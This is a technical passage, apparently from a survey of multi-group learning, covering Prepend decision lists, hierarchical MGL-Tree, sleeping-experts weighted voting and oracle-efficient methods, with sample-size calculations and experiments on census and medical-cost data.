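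ERM over a class with the replacement property also gives the guarantee, and it searches the same kind of rules as Prepend. But Prepend only has to find a rule that no single replacement improves by much, whereas ERM has to find the best rule in that large class. Researchers working on bias bounties, which reward outsiders for finding groups that a model performs badly on, independently proposed an update nearly identical to Prepend's.

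### One correction in the three-region example

In the three-region example, ERM returns "always negative", with an overall error of 7/18. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the sample is so large that training errors match population errors. On group 1, "always positive" beats the current predictor by 7/12 − 5/12 = 1/6. On group 2, "always negative" is already the best hypothesis. Prepend therefore adds one line, and the list becomes "if the person is in group 1, predict positive; otherwise predict negative".

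This is the rule that meets both groups' targets, and it lowers the overall error to 5/18. The search ends after this one correction.

A list that puts group 2 first fails, even if it uses the best hypothesis for each group. An example is the list "if the person is in group 2, predict negative; otherwise, if the person is in group 1, predict positive". Everyone in region B gets a negative prediction from the first line, which leaves group 1's error 1/6 above its target. If Prepend produced this list, it would detect the gap and put group 1 at the front again.

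### Why no simple score can fix the order

Tosh and Hsu prove that the search cannot, in general, be replaced by sorting the pairs of groups and hypotheses by a score that depends only on the sample size, the group's share of the sample and the hypothesis's training error on the group. Placing small groups first is one example of such a sort.

The two populations from the previous section show why. They have the same group masses and group errors, so with enough data any such score gives the same order in both. But group 1 must come first in the original population, while group 2 must come first in the second, which has positive shares of 5/6, 1/3 and 1/3.

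Prepend finds the right order in the second population too. Both hypotheses have an overall error of 1/2 there, so ERM may return either. Suppose it returns "always negative".

| List after each step | Overall error | Error on group 1 | Error on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 9/18 | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Group 1 positive; otherwise negative | 7/18 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| Group 2 negative; otherwise group 1 positive; otherwise negative | 5/18 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
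| *Target* | | 5/12 | 1/3 |

After the first correction, the list's error on group 2 is 1/2, although the group's best hypothesis has an error of only 1/3. This gap shows that "positive" was the wrong answer for region B. The score can't show this because it measures each hypothesis separately, whereas Prepend measures the current list, whose error on group 2 depends on what the line for group 1 predicts for people who belong to both groups.

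Tosh and Hsu's own construction uses three labels. Three quarters of the shared people have a label that neither hypothesis ever predicts. The remaining quarter have the label that one of the hypotheses predicts, and which group must come first depends on which hypothesis that is. In one population, the first hypothesis errs on 3/4 of the shared people and the second errs on all of them, and in the other population these rates are reversed. Errors on the unshared people offset this difference, so it cannot be seen in the group errors.

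### Why the search ends

The table also shows that a correction can raise another group's error. The first correction raised group 2's error from 1/3 to 1/2. But the corrections cannot undo one another forever, because each one lowers the overall training error.

Suppose Prepend replaces the list $f$ with $f'$ by adding the pair $(g, h)$. The two lists differ only on $g$, where $f'$ follows $h$. Write $P_n(g)$ for the group's share of the training sample. Then

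$$L_n(f) - L_n(f') = P_n(g)\,\bigl(L_n(f \mid g) - L_n(h \mid g)\bigr) \ge P_n(g)\,\varepsilon_n(g).$$

If every group makes up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the sample and the tolerance is $\tau$ for all of them, each correction lowers the overall training error by at least $\gamma\tau$. The error starts at $\alpha$, the training error of the ERM hypothesis, and cannot fall below zero, so Prepend makes at most $\alpha/(\gamma\tau)$ corrections. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, that is at most 30. This bound doesn't depend on the number of groups, but more groups make each round slower because the learner has to check them all.

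A group can return to the front of the list several times. Its newest line covers all its members, so its older lines have no effect and the developer can delete them. The finished list therefore needs at most one line per group.

### Long lists and overfitting

For the guarantee to hold for new people, the list's training error on each group must be close to its true error. The union bound ensures this for the members of $H$, which the developer fixed before seeing the data. But Prepend builds the list by searching for improvements on the training sample. Some of these improvements may be due to chance, and a longer list can contain more of them.

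Tosh and Hsu handle this by counting the possible lists. There are at most $|G|^T |H|^{T+1}$ lists with $T$ lines, so the logarithm of their number is roughly $T \ln(|G|\,|H|)$. Let $K = \ln(|G|\,|H|/\delta)$ and let $n_g$ be the number of members of group $g$ in the sample. Then every such list has a training error on group $g$ within about $\sqrt{TK/n_g}$ of its true error on that group.

The tolerance $\tau$ affects the result in two ways. A smaller $\tau$ leaves less excess error on the training data, but it also permits a longer list, with up to $1/(\gamma\tau)$ lines. The total excess error is of order

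$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{K}{\gamma\,\tau\,n_g}}.$$

The two terms are equal when $\tau = (K/(\gamma n_g))^{1/3}$, which gives the cube-root rate in Tosh and Hsu's theorem. Since the smallest group has about $\gamma n$ members in a sample of $n$ people, an excess error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every group requires

$$n \quad\text{of order}\quad \frac{1}{\varepsilon^3\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{|G|\,|H|}{\delta}.$$

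Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this sample requirement by eight, and halving the smallest mass multiplies it by four. At the best known rate, the same changes multiply it by four and two, respectively. For mass-weighted excess error, Okoroafor puts Prepend's requirement at about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples, compared with the optimal $1/\varepsilon^2$. Tosh and Hsu prove a similar cube-root bound for infinite families, in which the larger of the dimensions of the groups and the hypotheses replaces the logarithm of the number of pairs.

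### What the published constant amounts to

The first version of Tosh and Hsu's paper gives an explicit constant. Prepend meets the guarantee with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{22^3 \cdot 4}{\varepsilon^3\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{16\,|G|\,|H|}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0.1$, 1,000 groups, 1,000 hypotheses and 95 percent confidence, the bound requires about $8 \times 10^{10}$ examples. This is the product of the constant 42,592, the factor $1/(\varepsilon^3\gamma^2)$, which is 100,000, and the logarithm, which is about 19.6. The bound is useful for showing how the requirement scales, but it is too large to use to choose a study's sample size. The revised paper states the result with an unspecified constant.

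Much of this figure comes from the general theorem the proof relies on. For finite classes, one can instead apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the possible lists. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the ERM hypothesis errs on at most half the sample, which is certain if $H$ contains "always positive" and "always negative". Prepend then makes at most about 100 corrections, so there are at most $10^{603}$ possible lists. Estimating the error of every list on every group to within 0.04 takes about 437,000 members per group, or 4.4 million people in total. The excess error then stays below 0.1, even after including the much smaller error in estimating the hypotheses.

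That is about 19,000 times fewer than the published bound, but still more than 100 times the roughly 35,000 people needed to estimate the error of every hypothesis on every group to within 0.05. The remaining factor is mostly due to the length of the list. Both calculations give amounts of data that are sufficient, but Prepend may need less.

A developer can therefore treat the tolerance as a setting to tune on separate validation data.

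### Adding noise to reduce overfitting

Counting all possible lists is pessimistic, since the learner outputs only one. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) modifies the algorithm so that no single training example has much influence on which list it outputs. The modified algorithm adds random noise to every comparison and to the threshold. This technique comes from differential privacy, the study of computations whose results hardly depend on any one person's data. A procedure with this property cannot overfit much, because overfitting means depending heavily on accidents of the sample.

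Their test also takes group size into account. It adds a line if

$$P_n(g)\,\bigl(L_n(f \mid g) - L_n(h \mid g)\bigr) + \text{noise} \ge \lambda + \text{noise}.$$

Ignoring the noise, a group with 1 percent of the sample must have a gap ten times as large as that of a group with 10 percent.

A rough calculation gives the resulting rate. Each correction lowers the overall error by about $\lambda$, so there are at most about $1/\lambda$ corrections. Changing one example changes a comparison by about $1/n$, and noise of size $1/(n\rho)$ hides this change up to a privacy loss of $\rho$. The losses accumulate with the square root of the number of corrections, to about $\rho/\sqrt{\lambda}$, and comparisons that do not lead to a correction cost almost nothing. The mass-weighted excess error is therefore of order

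$$\lambda + \frac{1}{n\rho} + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

With $\rho = n^{-3/5}$ and $\lambda = n^{-2/5}$, all three terms equal $n^{-2/5}$, so the theorem bounds each group's excess error by $n^{-2/5}/P_n(g)$, up to logarithmic factors. Prepend's bound shrinks more slowly, as $n^{-1/3}$.

The new bound is not better for every group. The table shows the number of examples needed for an excess error of 0.05 on the smallest group, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

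| Method | Order of the sample size | Smallest mass 25% | Smallest mass 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepend | $1/(\varepsilon^3\gamma^2)$ | 128,000 | 80 million |
| Shaky Prepend | $1/(\varepsilon\gamma)^{5/2}$ | 57,000 | 179 million |
| Best known rate | $1/(\varepsilon^2\gamma)$ | 1,600 | 40,000 |

By these formulas, Shaky Prepend needs fewer examples than Prepend only if $\gamma$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. But its bound is clearly better for large groups in a family that also contains small ones, because Prepend's bound for every group depends on the smallest group mass in the family.

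Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which the groups are intervals on a line. One simulation used a few coarse groups, some of which split into finer ones, with only 120 training points in each of 20 runs. Group Prepend, a variant with the size-weighted test but no noise, had the lowest overall and worst-group loss. Shaky Prepend came second, ahead of the original Prepend and a weighted-voting method. The benefit in this simulation seems to come from demanding more evidence for small groups, since the version without noise did better.

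Their other simulations offer some practical guidance:

- With 26,000 training points, choosing the settings by worst-group loss on validation data improved worst-group loss. With 260 points, worst-group loss was too noisy a criterion, and overall loss was often the more reliable one.
- When predictions are numbers, a correction can move the current prediction only part of the way towards the new hypothesis. Allowing the developer to choose between half steps and full steps lowered both overall and worst-group loss, although the theoretical rate stays the same.

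### Nested groups

The extra data requirement disappears when the groups are nested. Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, study families in which two groups overlap only if one contains the other. For example, a developer might divide the population by race, then each racial group by sex, and each of those groups by age. The groups form a tree, with the whole population at the root and the finest groups as leaves.

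Their algorithm, MGL-Tree, visits every group once, from coarse to fine:

1. Run ERM on all the training data and assign the result to the root.
2. At each further group, run ERM on that group's examples and compare the result with the hypothesis that the group's parent uses. If the new hypothesis has a lower training error on the group by at least the tolerance, assign it to the group. Otherwise the group inherits the parent's hypothesis.
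3. To predict for a new person, use the hypothesis of the smallest group that contains the person.

The fixed order from coarse to fine works here because the groups are nested. Whenever two groups overlap, one contains the other, and the smaller one takes precedence for the members they share.

The proof assumes that the training error of every hypothesis on every group $g$ is within $u_g$ of its true error, and that the tolerance is $2u_g$. When the algorithm reaches $g$, it has not yet changed the predictor anywhere in the group, so the current predictor agrees with a single hypothesis from $H$ on all of $g$. The error estimates for $H$ therefore apply to the predictor on $g$, and the proof does not need to count trees or lists.

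If the group inherits its parent's hypothesis, that hypothesis has training error within $2u_g$ of the best, so its true error is within $4u_g$ of the best. If the group receives a new hypothesis, the excess error is at most $2u_g$.

Later corrections cannot spoil this. Suppose the algorithm replaces a hypothesis $h$ with $h'$ on a smaller group $s$ inside $g$. Then

$$L(h' \mid s) \le L_n(h' \mid s) + u_s \le L_n(h \mid s) - 2u_s + u_s \le L(h \mid s).$$

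The true error on $s$ does not rise, so the error on any group that contains $s$ does not rise either. The error on groups disjoint from $s$ does not change. In the three-region example, by contrast, a correction for one group could raise the error on another because the two groups only partly overlapped.

For finite classes, Deng and Hsu obtain the bound

$$L(f \mid g) \le \min_{h \in H} L(h \mid g) + 36\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|G|\,|H|) + \ln(8/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

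for all groups simultaneously. This has the same form as the best known rate for arbitrary groups, and the predictor is an ordinary decision tree that uses no randomness. They prove a similar bound for infinite hypothesis classes of finite VC dimension.

The constant is again too large for planning sample sizes. With 54 groups, 1,000 hypotheses and 95 percent confidence, the formula requires 3.5 million members of each group for an excess error of 0.1. Using Hoeffding's inequality for the estimates lowers this to about 11,700. The corresponding calculation for Prepend, with a list of at most 54 lines, gives about 188,000.

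One could also train a separate hypothesis on each leaf, as in the cell-by-cell method, but the predictions for a large group are then only as accurate as those for its small leaves. If a group consists of 100 leaves of equal size, each hypothesis is trained on only a hundredth of the group's examples, and the bound for the group is about ten times as large as if the learner could use all the examples together.

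### Experiments on census data

Deng and Hsu tested MGL-Tree on twelve datasets from the US census. Nine covered California, New York and Florida, with three tasks in each state: predicting whether a person earns more than \$50,000, has a job, or has public health insurance. These nine datasets each had between 71,379 and 376,035 people. The other three combined data from 18 states for the same tasks.

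| Groups by | Datasets | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sex, age | Single states | 54 |
| Race, sex, education | Single states | 66 |
| State, race, sex | 18 states combined | 342 |
| State, race, age | 18 states combined | 450 |

The hypothesis classes were logistic regression, decision trees of depth 2, 4 or 8, and two methods that combine many trees (random forests and XGBoost). For each class, Deng and Hsu compared MGL-Tree with ERM on all the data, Prepend, and a separate ERM hypothesis for each group. They measured the error on every group in a held-out fifth of the data and repeated this over ten random splits.

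MGL-Tree matched or beat both forms of ERM across the datasets, and it matched or beat Prepend on almost all groups. The improvements were largest for the simplest model classes, such as trees of depth 2, and often close to zero for random forests and XGBoost. A flexible model trained on everyone may already come close to the lowest possible error on many groups. But on the California employment data, MGL-Tree with logistic regression had clearly lower error than an ordinary random forest on almost all groups.

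Prepend uses hypotheses trained on small groups more readily than MGL-Tree does. Deng and Hsu list which logistic regression each algorithm applies to each of the 36 leaves that combine race, sex and age. On the employment data, Prepend uses the leaf's own hypothesis on all 36 leaves and MGL-Tree on 26, and the two have similar errors on most groups. On the California income data, Prepend uses the leaf's own hypothesis on 28 leaves and MGL-Tree on only 10. On the other 26 leaves, MGL-Tree uses a hypothesis trained on a whole racial group or on everyone. MGL-Tree has lower error than Prepend on many groups in this dataset.

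Deng and Hsu conclude that Prepend can overfit to small groups, which fits the simulations in which a size-weighted test improved Prepend. But the comparison also depends on the tolerance, since a larger tolerance would make Prepend add fewer lines for small groups.

Some groups are small even though the datasets are large. The California employment data contains 3,531 people in the Native category, divided among six leaves. Even the less demanding calculation above requires 11,700 members for an excess error of 0.1, so the theory guarantees little for these leaves. For four of the six, MGL-Tree uses the hypothesis trained on everyone.

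Nesting also limits which groups a developer can specify. A tree that splits by race and then by sex has groups for Black women and white women, but not for women as a whole. Splitting by sex first would add a group for all women but leave out the groups for each race as a whole. Deng and Hsu report similar findings for every attribute order they tried.

If a group is missing from the tree but is a union of disjoint groups in the tree, its excess error is at most the weighted average of theirs. For a union of $k$ groups, this gives a bound at most $\sqrt{k}$ times what it would be if the union were in the tree. Women are a union of six groups by race and sex, so the factor is at most about 2.4. But in a tree that splits on ten yes-or-no attributes in turn, the people with a yes for the last attribute are a union of 512 leaves, and the factor can reach about 23.

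## Combining hypotheses from all groups by weighted voting

Prepend's proof requires a lot of data because it has to cover every list the search could produce. Weighted voting doesn't use a list. The learner keeps every hypothesis for every group, gives each one a weight, and adjusts the weights while processing the training examples one at a time. The technique comes from online learning, the theory of prediction in a sequence of rounds.

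### Experts that are sometimes asleep

In the basic version of the problem, $N$ prediction rules, called experts, each make a prediction in every round. The learner follows one expert, chosen at random with probability proportional to its current weight. The learner then sees the true label and shifts weight towards the experts that were right. The learner's regret to an expert is its total loss minus that expert's total loss. Standard algorithms keep the regret after $T$ rounds to order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for any sequence of cases, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

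This guarantee covers only the whole sequence. If the experts are the two hypotheses from the three-region example, the learner will do about as well as "always negative" overall but may be far from group 1's target.

In the sleeping-experts problem, which dates from 1997, only some experts are awake in each round, and the learner may follow only those. For example, one expert might make predictions only for patients over 70. The learner must do nearly as well as each expert on the rounds when that expert is awake. If expert $e$ is awake in $T_e$ rounds, good algorithms keep the regret over those rounds to order

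$$\sqrt{T_e \ln N}.$$

With a million experts and an expert that is awake 10,000 times, this is about 372 mistakes, or 0.037 per round, leaving out constants.

### One expert for each group and hypothesis

Blum and Lykouris turned the multi-group problem into a sleeping-experts problem by making a separate copy of each hypothesis for each group. The expert $(g, h)$ predicts with $h$ and is awake only when the current person belongs to $g$. Its sleeping regret is then exactly the learner's regret to $h$ on the members of $g$. If $T_g$ members of the group arrive, the learner's total loss on them exceeds that of the best hypothesis for the group by at most order

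$$\sqrt{T_g \ln(|G|\,|H|)}.$$

The bound holds for every group, however the groups overlap. New rules can also join partway through the sequence, because the algorithm can treat them as having been asleep until then. If someone finds a group for which the algorithm predicts poorly and proposes a better rule, the algorithm will do nearly as well as that rule on the group's later members.

In some applications the learner sees only some of the labels. A lender, for instance, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. For this case, Blum and Lykouris divide a sequence of $T$ people into blocks of length $T^{1/3}$, obtain the label of one random person in each block, and update the weights only on those people. This multiplies the regret bound by $T^{1/6}$, which is 10 for a million people. Two other methods have bounds that depend on the group's size instead of $T$ but grow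 linearly or exponentially with the number of groups.

### Two updates in the three-region example

In the three-region example, group 1 consists of regions A and B, group 2 consists of B and C, and the hypotheses are "always positive" and "always negative". This gives four experts.

| Region | Experts awake |
|---|---|
| A | (group 1, positive), (group 1, negative) |
| B | all four |
| C | (group 2, positive), (group 2, negative) |

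AdaNormalHedge, the algorithm that Blum and Lykouris recommend, keeps two numbers for each expert. $R$ is the learner's regret to the expert so far, and $C$ is the sum of the absolute differences between their losses in each round, both over the rounds when the expert was awake. The expert's weight is

$$w = \tfrac12\bigl[\Phi(R+1,\,C+1) - \Phi(R-1,\,C+1)\bigr], \qquad \Phi(R,C) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\max(0,R)^2}{3C}\right).$$

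At the start $R$ and $C$ are zero, so every expert has weight $\tfrac12(e^{1/3}-1) = 0.198$.

Suppose the first person is from region B and has a positive label. All four experts are awake with equal weights, so the learner answers "positive" with probability 1/2, and its expected loss is 0.5. The positive experts have a loss of 0, so their $R$ is 0.5. The negative experts have a loss of 1, so their $R$ is $-0.5$. $C$ is now 0.5 for all four. Each positive expert's weight rises to $\tfrac12(e^{0.5}-1) = 0.324$, and each negative expert's weight falls to $\tfrac12(e^{1/18}-1) = 0.029$.

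The second person is from region C and has a negative label. Only group 2's experts are awake, so the learner answers "positive" with probability $0.324/(0.324+0.029)$, or 92 percent. The learner is probably wrong, so weight moves from group 2's positive expert to its negative one. Group 1's experts are asleep and keep their weights.

| Expert | Weight at the start | After the person from B | After the person from C |
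|---|---|---|---|
| (group 1, positive) | 0.198 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| (group 1, negative) | 0.198 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| (group 2, positive) | 0.198 | 0.324 | 0.264 |
| (group 2, negative) | 0.198 | 0.029 | 0.160 |

The learner would label the next person "positive" with probability 92 percent if they are in region A, 76 percent in B and 62 percent in C. The same set of weights gives a different prediction in each region, even though each hypothesis gives everyone the same label.

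The regret bounds largely determine the learner's long-run predictions. If the learner answers "positive" in region B with probability $b$, its error on group 1 is $7/12 - b/6$, and the target is 5/12. An excess error of at most 0.01 therefore requires $b$ to be at least 0.94. The guarantee is loose for region C. Nobody in C has a positive label, but positive answers in B bring group 2's error below its target, so the learner could answer "positive" for about a third of the people in C and still meet the target. A developer who cares about region C should add it to $G$ as a group.

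### From a sequence to a fixed sample

A developer usually has a fixed training sample and wants a finished predictor. Tosh and Hsu obtain one by presenting the sample to the algorithm as if it were a sequence:

1. Use half of the examples to count the members of each group, and set a learning rate for the group's experts. The learning rate controls how quickly an expert's weight changes.
2. Run a sleeping-experts algorithm on the other half, one example at a time, and record the weights it held before each example.
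3. To predict for a new person, pick one of these rounds at random. Among the experts awake for this person, draw one with probability proportional to its weight in that round, and use its hypothesis.

Their algorithm, MLC-Hedge, needs the first step because the best learning rate depends on the group's size. With learning rate $\eta$ and $n_g$ group members, its regret on the group is at most about

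$$\frac{\ln(|G|\,|H|)}{\eta} + 1.72\,\eta\,n_g,$$

plus a smaller term. A rate of $\sqrt{\ln(|G|\,|H|)/n_g}$ makes both terms grow with the square root of $n_g$. If the developer instead used the rate suited to the whole sample for every group, the bound for a group with 1 percent of the examples would be almost four times as large.

Sun and colleagues use an algorithm that adapts to group sizes automatically, so they don't have to split the sample. The algorithm adds an extra $\ln \ln n$ to the logarithm of the number of pairs. With a million examples, 1,000 groups, 1,000 hypotheses and 95 percent confidence, this increases a term of about 17.5 by 2.6. They also average the experts' probabilities over all rounds, so each answer has the same probability as if a round were drawn at random.

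### Why the conversion must hold for all groups at once

The weights in each round depend only on earlier examples, so the next example is a fresh test of them. Over many rounds, the learner's average loss on a group's members should therefore be close to the average population error of its successive predictors on that group. The regret bound compares this loss with that of the group's best hypothesis. Write $m_g$ for the expected number of group members among the examples on which the algorithm runs, and $\mathrm{Reg}_g$ for the regret to that hypothesis. Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final predictor's excess error on every group is at most

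$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_g}{m_g} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|G|/\delta)}{m_g}} + \frac{\ln(|G|/\delta)}{m_g}.$$

The last two terms account for chance differences between the fresh tests and the true group errors. Because each round's weights depend on earlier examples, Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, and the proof uses a related inequality that allows this dependence.

The usual conversion for online algorithms only has to control the overall error. In multi-group learning, a single predictor has to meet a separate target for each group, and all these bounds have to hold at once, so the proof applies the union bound over the groups. For 1,000 groups and 95 percent confidence, this makes the middle term 1.8 times as large as it would be for a single group. Okoroafor points out that a regret bound that holds only on average, for each group separately, is not enough to guarantee all the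 bounds at once.

Using all rounds in the final predictor also matters. Suppose the weights from odd rounds give an error 0.1 above the target on group 1 and 0.1 below it on group 2, and the weights from even rounds do the reverse. No single round meets the target on both groups, but a predictor that picks a round at random, with odd and even equally likely, has an expected error equal to the target on each.

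### The rate and what it costs

Combining the regret bound with the conversion gives Tosh and Hsu's main result. With high probability, the randomized predictor's excess error on every group is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|G|\,|H|)}{n_g}},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of group members in the training sample. As Tosh and Hsu note, a learner who knew in advance that only group $g$ mattered could run ERM on its members and get an excess error of order $\sqrt{\ln|H|/n_g}$. With 1,000 hypotheses, covering 1,000 groups at once makes the bound only 1.4 times as large, and covering a million groups makes it 1.7 times as large. Unlike Prepend's bound, this one does not depend on the size of the smallest group.

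The published theorem has a leading constant of 60 and requires about 12.5 million members of each group for 1,000 groups, 1,000 hypotheses, 95 percent confidence and an excess error of 0.1. Inserting MLC-Hedge's regret bound into the inequality above gives about 22,000 members of each group in the half of the sample on which the algorithm runs, or 44,000 in the whole sample, ignoring errors in the estimated group sizes. The corresponding figure for Prepend was 437,000 when the smallest group makes up a tenth of the population. Both figures are sufficient, and either method may need less.

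The first practical drawback of the better rate is that the predictor is randomized, so the same patient could get different answers on two visits. For numerical predictions and a convex loss such as squared error, the developer can instead output the weighted average of the awake experts' predictions, which never has a higher expected loss than drawing one at random. For yes-or-no answers, always giving the more likely answer can double a group's error, but Okoroafor has a safer way to remove the randomness when the inputs have a computable order.

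The method also requires a lot of computation. A thousand groups and a thousand hypotheses make a million experts, and the learner has to update every awake expert in every round. The finished predictor also needs the weights from every round, so with 50,000 rounds the developer must either store 50 billion numbers or recompute them from the training data. This direct approach is impossible with an infinite comparison class.

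The weighted-voting predictor is also harder to read than a decision list. Hsu describes it as a random ensemble with one member per round, each roughly as complicated as a big decision list. A developer who must explain individual decisions may reasonably prefer Prepend, even if it needs more data.

### Training one hypothesis per group first

Tosh and Hsu also describe a variant that does not need a weight for every hypothesis in $H$. The learner uses half the data to train one hypothesis $\hat h_g$ per group by ERM. It then runs the weighted-voting method on the other half, with these hypotheses in place of $H$.

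To bound the error on group $g$, it is enough to compete with $\hat h_g$ on that group, because $\hat h_g$ is already close to the group's best hypothesis. The learner can therefore use a single expert per group, or 1,000 experts instead of a million in the example above. The comparison class may now be infinite. If its VC dimension is $d$, the excess error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \ln n + \ln(|G|/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

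In the three-region example, ERM on a large sample selects "always positive" for group 1 and "always negative" for group 2. With one expert per group, the prediction is then positive for everyone in A and negative for everyone in C. The vote matters only in B, where group 1's target pushes the prediction towards "positive". The result approaches the rule that is positive on A and B and negative on C, which had the lowest overall error in the original table.

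Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, developed a similar method for people who arrive in sequence. Each group has its own online learner, which updates on every member of the group, even when the combined method followed another group's learner in that round. AdaNormalHedge then chooses among the learners for the groups to which the current person belongs. If a group's learner has regret $\alpha_g$ to the best hypothesis on the group's members, the combined method has regret of at most

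$$\alpha_g + O\bigl(\sqrt{T_g \ln|G|}\bigr).$$

The first term comes from learning a good hypothesis for the group, and the second from combining the groups. If an efficient online learner exists for $H$, the running time grows with the number of groups but not with the number of hypotheses. Such a learner exists for linear regression, where $H$ is infinite.

### Experiments on groupwise regret

Acharya and colleagues tested this method on linear regression with squared error. They compared it with a single online ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, trained on everyone seen so far. The combined method used one such regression for each group and one for the whole population. Both methods had group membership among their input features.

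The researchers used three datasets:

- Synthetic data on 100,000 people, each with 20 features, one of three shapes and one of two colors. Every shape and color had its own linear model, and in the main version a person's label was the average of the two models that applied.
- Medical costs of 1,338 people, with 11 groups by age, sex, smoking and body mass index.
- Incomes of 49,531 people from census data, with 12 groups by age, education, sex and race.

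The table shows the regret at the end of the sequence, averaged over ten random orders of the same data. Regret compares a method's total loss on a group with that of the best linear model fitted to the whole group afterwards, and is negative when the method did better than this model.

| Group | People | Loss of best linear model | Baseline's regret | Combined method's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
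| Synthetic: circles | 49,857 | 23.57 | 15.25 | 0.73 |
| Synthetic: green | 59,985 | 38.81 | 10.02 | −14.13 |
| Medical costs: smokers | 274 | 0.90 | 5.06 | 1.47 |
| Medical costs: aged 35 or under | 574 | 5.40 | 0.55 | −1.58 |
| Medical costs: everyone | 1,338 | 12.10 | 1.13 | −3.43 |
| Income: Black | 4,694 | 94.58 | 6.16 | 2.79 |
| Income: other race | 406 | 7.50 | 3.28 | 3.21 |
| Income: everyone | 49,531 | 1,506.92 | 18.25 | −18.51 |

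The combined method had lower average regret on every group in all three datasets. Its total loss over everyone was lower than the baseline's by 45 percent on the synthetic data, 34 percent on medical costs, and only 2 percent on incomes. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the income groups have similar best models, so one model serves them all fairly well. For the two smallest racial groups in the income dataset, the improvement was smaller than the variation between random orders.

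Regret can be negative because many people belong to several groups. For these people, the method combines several linear models, and the combination can fit better than any single linear model.

Regret was still large for small groups. On the 274 smokers, the combined method cut the total loss from 5.96 to 2.37, but the best linear model for smokers had a loss of only 0.90. The regret was therefore 1.47, which is larger than the best linear model's loss.

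As the theory predicts, the method also worked when the order of the data was not random. When all red people in the synthetic data came before all green ones, the baseline's regret on the green group rose to 24.10, while the combined method's was −2.63.

The baseline was weak, however. A single linear model with group indicators can shift its predictions up or down for a group, but every other feature has the same effect for everyone. Much of the gain may therefore come from fitting separate coefficients for each group. The experiments did not include a more flexible single model or a decision list.

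## Learning when there are too many groups to list

Weighted voting needs little data even for a billion groups, but it keeps an expert for every pair of a group and a hypothesis. Training one hypothesis per group beforehand avoids listing every hypothesis, but the algorithm must still list every group. Rich families have too many groups to list. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about 3.5 billion intersections, because a group can require a yes, require a no or ignore each attribute, and thirty attributes give about 206 trillion. If groups are defined by decision trees that can split at any age or blood pressure, the family is infinite.

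Algorithms for such families use an ERM oracle, a subroutine that returns the best member of a class on weighted data. Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, explain that the oracle is a natural building block because heuristics such as stochastic gradient descent routinely solve these search problems in practice, even though the problems can be intractable in the worst case. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if the number of oracle calls and the amount of other computation grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$ and the VC dimensions.

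### Searching for a group and a hypothesis together

Prepend can already work without a list of groups, because each round uses only the group and hypothesis with the largest gap, and a joint oracle that searches both classes at once can return this pair. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) analyzes a version that uses a fresh part of the data for each search. Each correction lowers the overall error by at least $\varepsilon/2$, so there are at most $2/\varepsilon$ searches. Each search needs order $(d_G + d_H)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d_G$ and $d_H$ are the VC dimensions of the groups and the hypotheses. Reaching a mass-weighted excess error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes order $(d_G + d_H)/\varepsilon^3$ examples in total, up to logarithmic factors.

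They also show how to build a joint oracle from a classifier with three possible outputs: "positive", "negative" and "defer". If the classifier defers, the current prediction is kept. The people for whom it predicts "positive" or "negative" form the group. The loss is 1 if the classifier is wrong and the current predictor is right, −1 if the classifier is right and the current predictor is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classifier makes predictions for 100 of 1,000 patients, correcting 12 mistakes and introducing 4 new ones. Its average loss over all 1,000 patients is −0.008. The group has mass 0.1 and its error falls by 0.08, so its mass-weighted gap is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008. The classifier with the lowest average loss therefore gives the pair with the largest mass-weighted gap.

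This approach suits a developer who can define groups and hypotheses together, for example as decision trees whose leaves give one of the three answers. It does not directly cover the case where the developer specifies the group family and the comparison class separately.

### Sequential prediction without a list

Deng, Hsu and Liu studied the online setting, where people arrive one at a time. Their algorithm is a game between a pair player and a learner. The pair player uses a joint oracle to find pairs of a group and a hypothesis in which the hypothesis would have had lower error than the learner on the group's past members. The learner then solves a small optimization problem to choose a prediction that does well against those pairs.

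The regret bound assumes that no input is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a reference distribution from which the learner can draw samples. After $T$ people, the expected regret on each group is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,T \ln T}{\sigma}},$$

where $d$ is at least as large as both VC dimensions. With $\sigma = 1$, this would correspond to the best rate for a fixed sample, but two obstacles prevent the conversion. The pair player randomizes its choices with made-up examples, whose inputs come from the reference distribution. For independent training examples and $\sigma = 1$, that distribution is the unknown population itself, so the learner would need many additional people in every round. The bound also holds only on average for each group separately, whereas the multi-group guarantee must hold for all groups at once.

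For independent examples without extra inputs, Deng and colleagues instead rerun the bias-bounty paper's decision-list algorithm in each round on all earlier examples. The regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$, or $T^{-1/3}$ per person. Reaching an excess error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples, as many as the decision-list algorithm needs on its own.

### Proposing pairs from perturbed data

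Okoroafor keeps the game but replaces both the pair player and the learner's rule. The new pair player needs only the training examples. The algorithm presents $n$ examples one at a time, as in weighted voting, and does the following in each round:

1. Draw $n$ pairs. For each draw, add fresh random noise to the scores from the past examples, and ask the joint oracle for the pair with the highest total.
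2. To predict for a person, consider the drawn pairs whose group contains that person. Pick one of them at random and give its hypothesis's answer. If there are none, answer "positive".
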